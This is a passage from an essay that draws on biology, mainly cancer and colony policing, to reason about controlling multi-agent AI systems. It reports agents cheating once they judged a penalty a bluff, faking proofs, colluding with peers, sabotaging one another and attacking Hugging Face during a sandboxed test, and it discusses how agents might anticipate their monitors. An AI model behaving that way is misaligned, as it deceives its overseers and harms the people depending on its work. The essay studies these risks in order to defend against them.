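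This applies when one failure can harm the whole group, as one cancerous cell can harm a body, but not when the group can tolerate it, as a honeybee colony tolerates a laying worker. Limiting what any one agent can do makes the group more like a hive, so designers can add agents more safely.

The number of agents can also grow much faster than defences improve, as body size did in giant dog breeds. Someone who runs ten agents today can run 1,000 tomorrow with the same safeguards.

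How long a system runs matters as well as how many agents it has. *Thought Cancer in Autonomous Swarms*, a forum post, claims that harmful agents are likely to emerge in any multi-agent system over a long enough period, even an aligned one. This follows if the chance of a failure in any given period stays above some fixed level, because the risk accumulates. The post lists running for a long time without a reset as one cause. Restarting an agent clears whatever went wrong in its memory during the run, much as the gut lining sheds mutant cells, but a flaw in the model itself remains, like a mutation in the stem cells below the lining.

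### Limit spread between groups

The Cape bee clone and the Tasmanian devils' tumour survived by moving to new groups. A harmful trick can do the same among AI agents, and can outlast the agents that discovered it if it remains in a file that other agents read later.

Suppose a file stays available for 30 days, and on average a new group picks up the trick from it every 20 days. If each new group leaves behind a similar file, each file leads to an average of 1.5 more, and the trick spreads. If people remove each file after ten days, each leads to an average of only 0.5 more, and the trick dies out. *Interactive Alignment* recommends having procedures ready for finding whatever a rogue agent created or used and putting it out of other agents' reach.

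Separating groups completely would also block useful information, such as warnings about fake proofs. Shen and colleagues' design, for example, relies on agents sharing defences quickly. It would be better to restrict material of unknown origin. Social amoebae use surface proteins to separate themselves from other strains, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* proposes labels that record where information came from and determine what an agent may do with it. Such labels help only if agents cannot easily forge them, since parasitic Cape honeybee workers succeed partly by forging a queen's chemical signals.

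### Agents that foresee their police

Tumours escape T cells through chance mutations, not by anticipating them. An AI agent, however, may be able to work out in advance what its monitors respond to and behave well until it expects not to be caught. *Interactive Alignment* therefore adds a comparison with human insurgents to its comparison with bacteria.

However, an agent that thinks ahead can be deterred without being punished first. Prover-mu cheated only after it concluded that the threat of zero credit was a bluff, which suggests that a visible penalty might have stopped it. This evidence comes from one agent's notes. A penalty can also deter only agents that expect monitors to notice their cheating.

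Monitors could also look for signs that are harder for an agent to control. Reis and La Cava cite the argument that a model can hardly deceive people without representing the deception somewhere in its internal calculations. They warn that methods for reading those calculations become less reliable in unfamiliar situations. Immune cells do something a little like reading a model's calculations, since they respond to fragments of proteins from inside the cells they check.

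### Copies of one model

Mutations usually arise in one cell at a time, while copies of one model start with the same flaws. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of misbehaving in some new situation, and 1,000 agents meet that situation. If each agent failed independently, about ten would misbehave. If the copies always acted alike, there would be a 99% chance that none misbehaved and a 1% chance that all 1,000 did. The average is ten in both cases, but a defence built to handle ten misbehaving agents could fail against 1,000.

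The closest biological comparison to a flaw shared by identical agents is therefore an inherited fault, such as the TP53 mutation that people with Li-Fraumeni syndrome have in every cell. But each of those cells still needs further mutations of its own to become cancerous, whereas one unusual instruction may be enough to make a whole group of identical agents misbehave.

Copies of a model do not always act alike. DeepMind's agents, for example, split into cheaters and objectors. Developers can also repair every copy at once by correcting the model, whereas doctors cannot correct a mutation in all of a patient's cells. Using a different model as the monitor would help, though models trained on much the same data might miss the same things.

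Identical copies of an AI model won't necessarily cooperate like the cells of a body. A body's cells share an interest because nearly all their genes depend on the same eggs or sperm to be passed on. Two copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training, but one may be working for a buyer and the other for a seller. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude agents with conflicting instructions sabotaged one another's work.

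When copies do cooperate, people may not benefit. Hendrycks argued that kin selection would lead AIs to favour one another over humans. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a forum post about the Hugging Face attack, suggests that some agents helped one another because they came to treat the group as part of their identity. One agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, but that the group might find a general method. A commenter thought the agents were trading favours, which would not require a shared identity or shared weights. Nobody has tested which explanation is right, and both could be partly right.

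Either way, cooperation among agents doesn't show that they are behaving well. Aktipis makes the same point about tumours in Smithsonian Magazine's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand and Treat Cancer*, comparing them to the mafia because their cells cooperate to exploit the body.

The post also cites research in which language models could identify with their weights, a persona or a single conversation. Small changes in context shifted what the models identified with, which affected their behavior. Designers might use such changes to discourage loyalty to other copies, but messages from other agents could encourage it.

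### No agreed organism

Cancer is easy to define as cheating because all the cells belong to one body. AI agents act for many people and companies whose interests conflict. Agents that fix prices may cooperate with one another and serve their owners well at customers' expense, so whether they are cheating depends on the group in question.

Enforcers therefore need a rule before they can act. *A Criminology of Machines* notes that harmful or abnormal behaviour is hard to define in opaque systems, and expects that policing AI will require oversight across national borders. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, argues that blame is a human judgement that only norms or laws can formalise. He adds that agents may mean different things by the same words, and that no authority can make them agree without their consent.

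Still, many biological partners do not form a single organism. The bobtail squid polices only the bacteria in its own light organ, and some fig trees police only the wasps in their own fruits. A website, a company or a user could likewise set terms for the agents it deals with, even without general agreement on what counts as cheating.

Burgess's "downstream principle" gives a reason to expect this to work. It holds that whoever receives an offer has the final say over its outcome, because the receiver can always reject it. In the DeepMind run, the checking program was the receiver, and it could have rejected the fakes regardless of the agents' judgments of one another. But this protects only receivers who can refuse, and a customer facing several sellers with the same fixed price has no better offer to turn to.

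### Learning from failure

Elephants and whales evolved better defences against cancer because animals with weaker defences died. Their species survived each of these deaths. A society that relies on AI agents may not be able to learn from failures this way, if a single failure could end it.

This is a strong reason not to copy evolution's method, but the mechanisms it produced may still be useful. Some of them test for problems in advance, as when the body screens developing T cells before they can attack it. Developers can similarly test agents in isolated settings, although OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test.

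Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear power as evidence that people can make dangerous technologies safer despite competition, but they concede that AI may be harder to regulate. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas AI has a much wider range of uses, and even its makers poorly understand how it works. Airlines became safer partly by thoroughly investigating every accident, and the damage from each crash, though terrible, was limited. Limits on what each agent can do and on what passes between groups would help keep AI failures small enough to learn from.

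Designers can also plan ahead. Evolution depends on a suitable mutation arising, which may be why the *t* haplotype in mice still has no clear suppressor. A designer can put a safeguard in place before the first agent runs, and can choose one that would never have evolved because it benefits only outsiders.

But planning works only for problems that designers can foresee and effects that they measure. Selection depends on the number of offspring, so it reflects every effect a defence has on reproduction. Tyner and colleagues' cancer-resistant mice would have seemed a success if researchers had counted only tumours, but they aged early and died sooner than normal mice.
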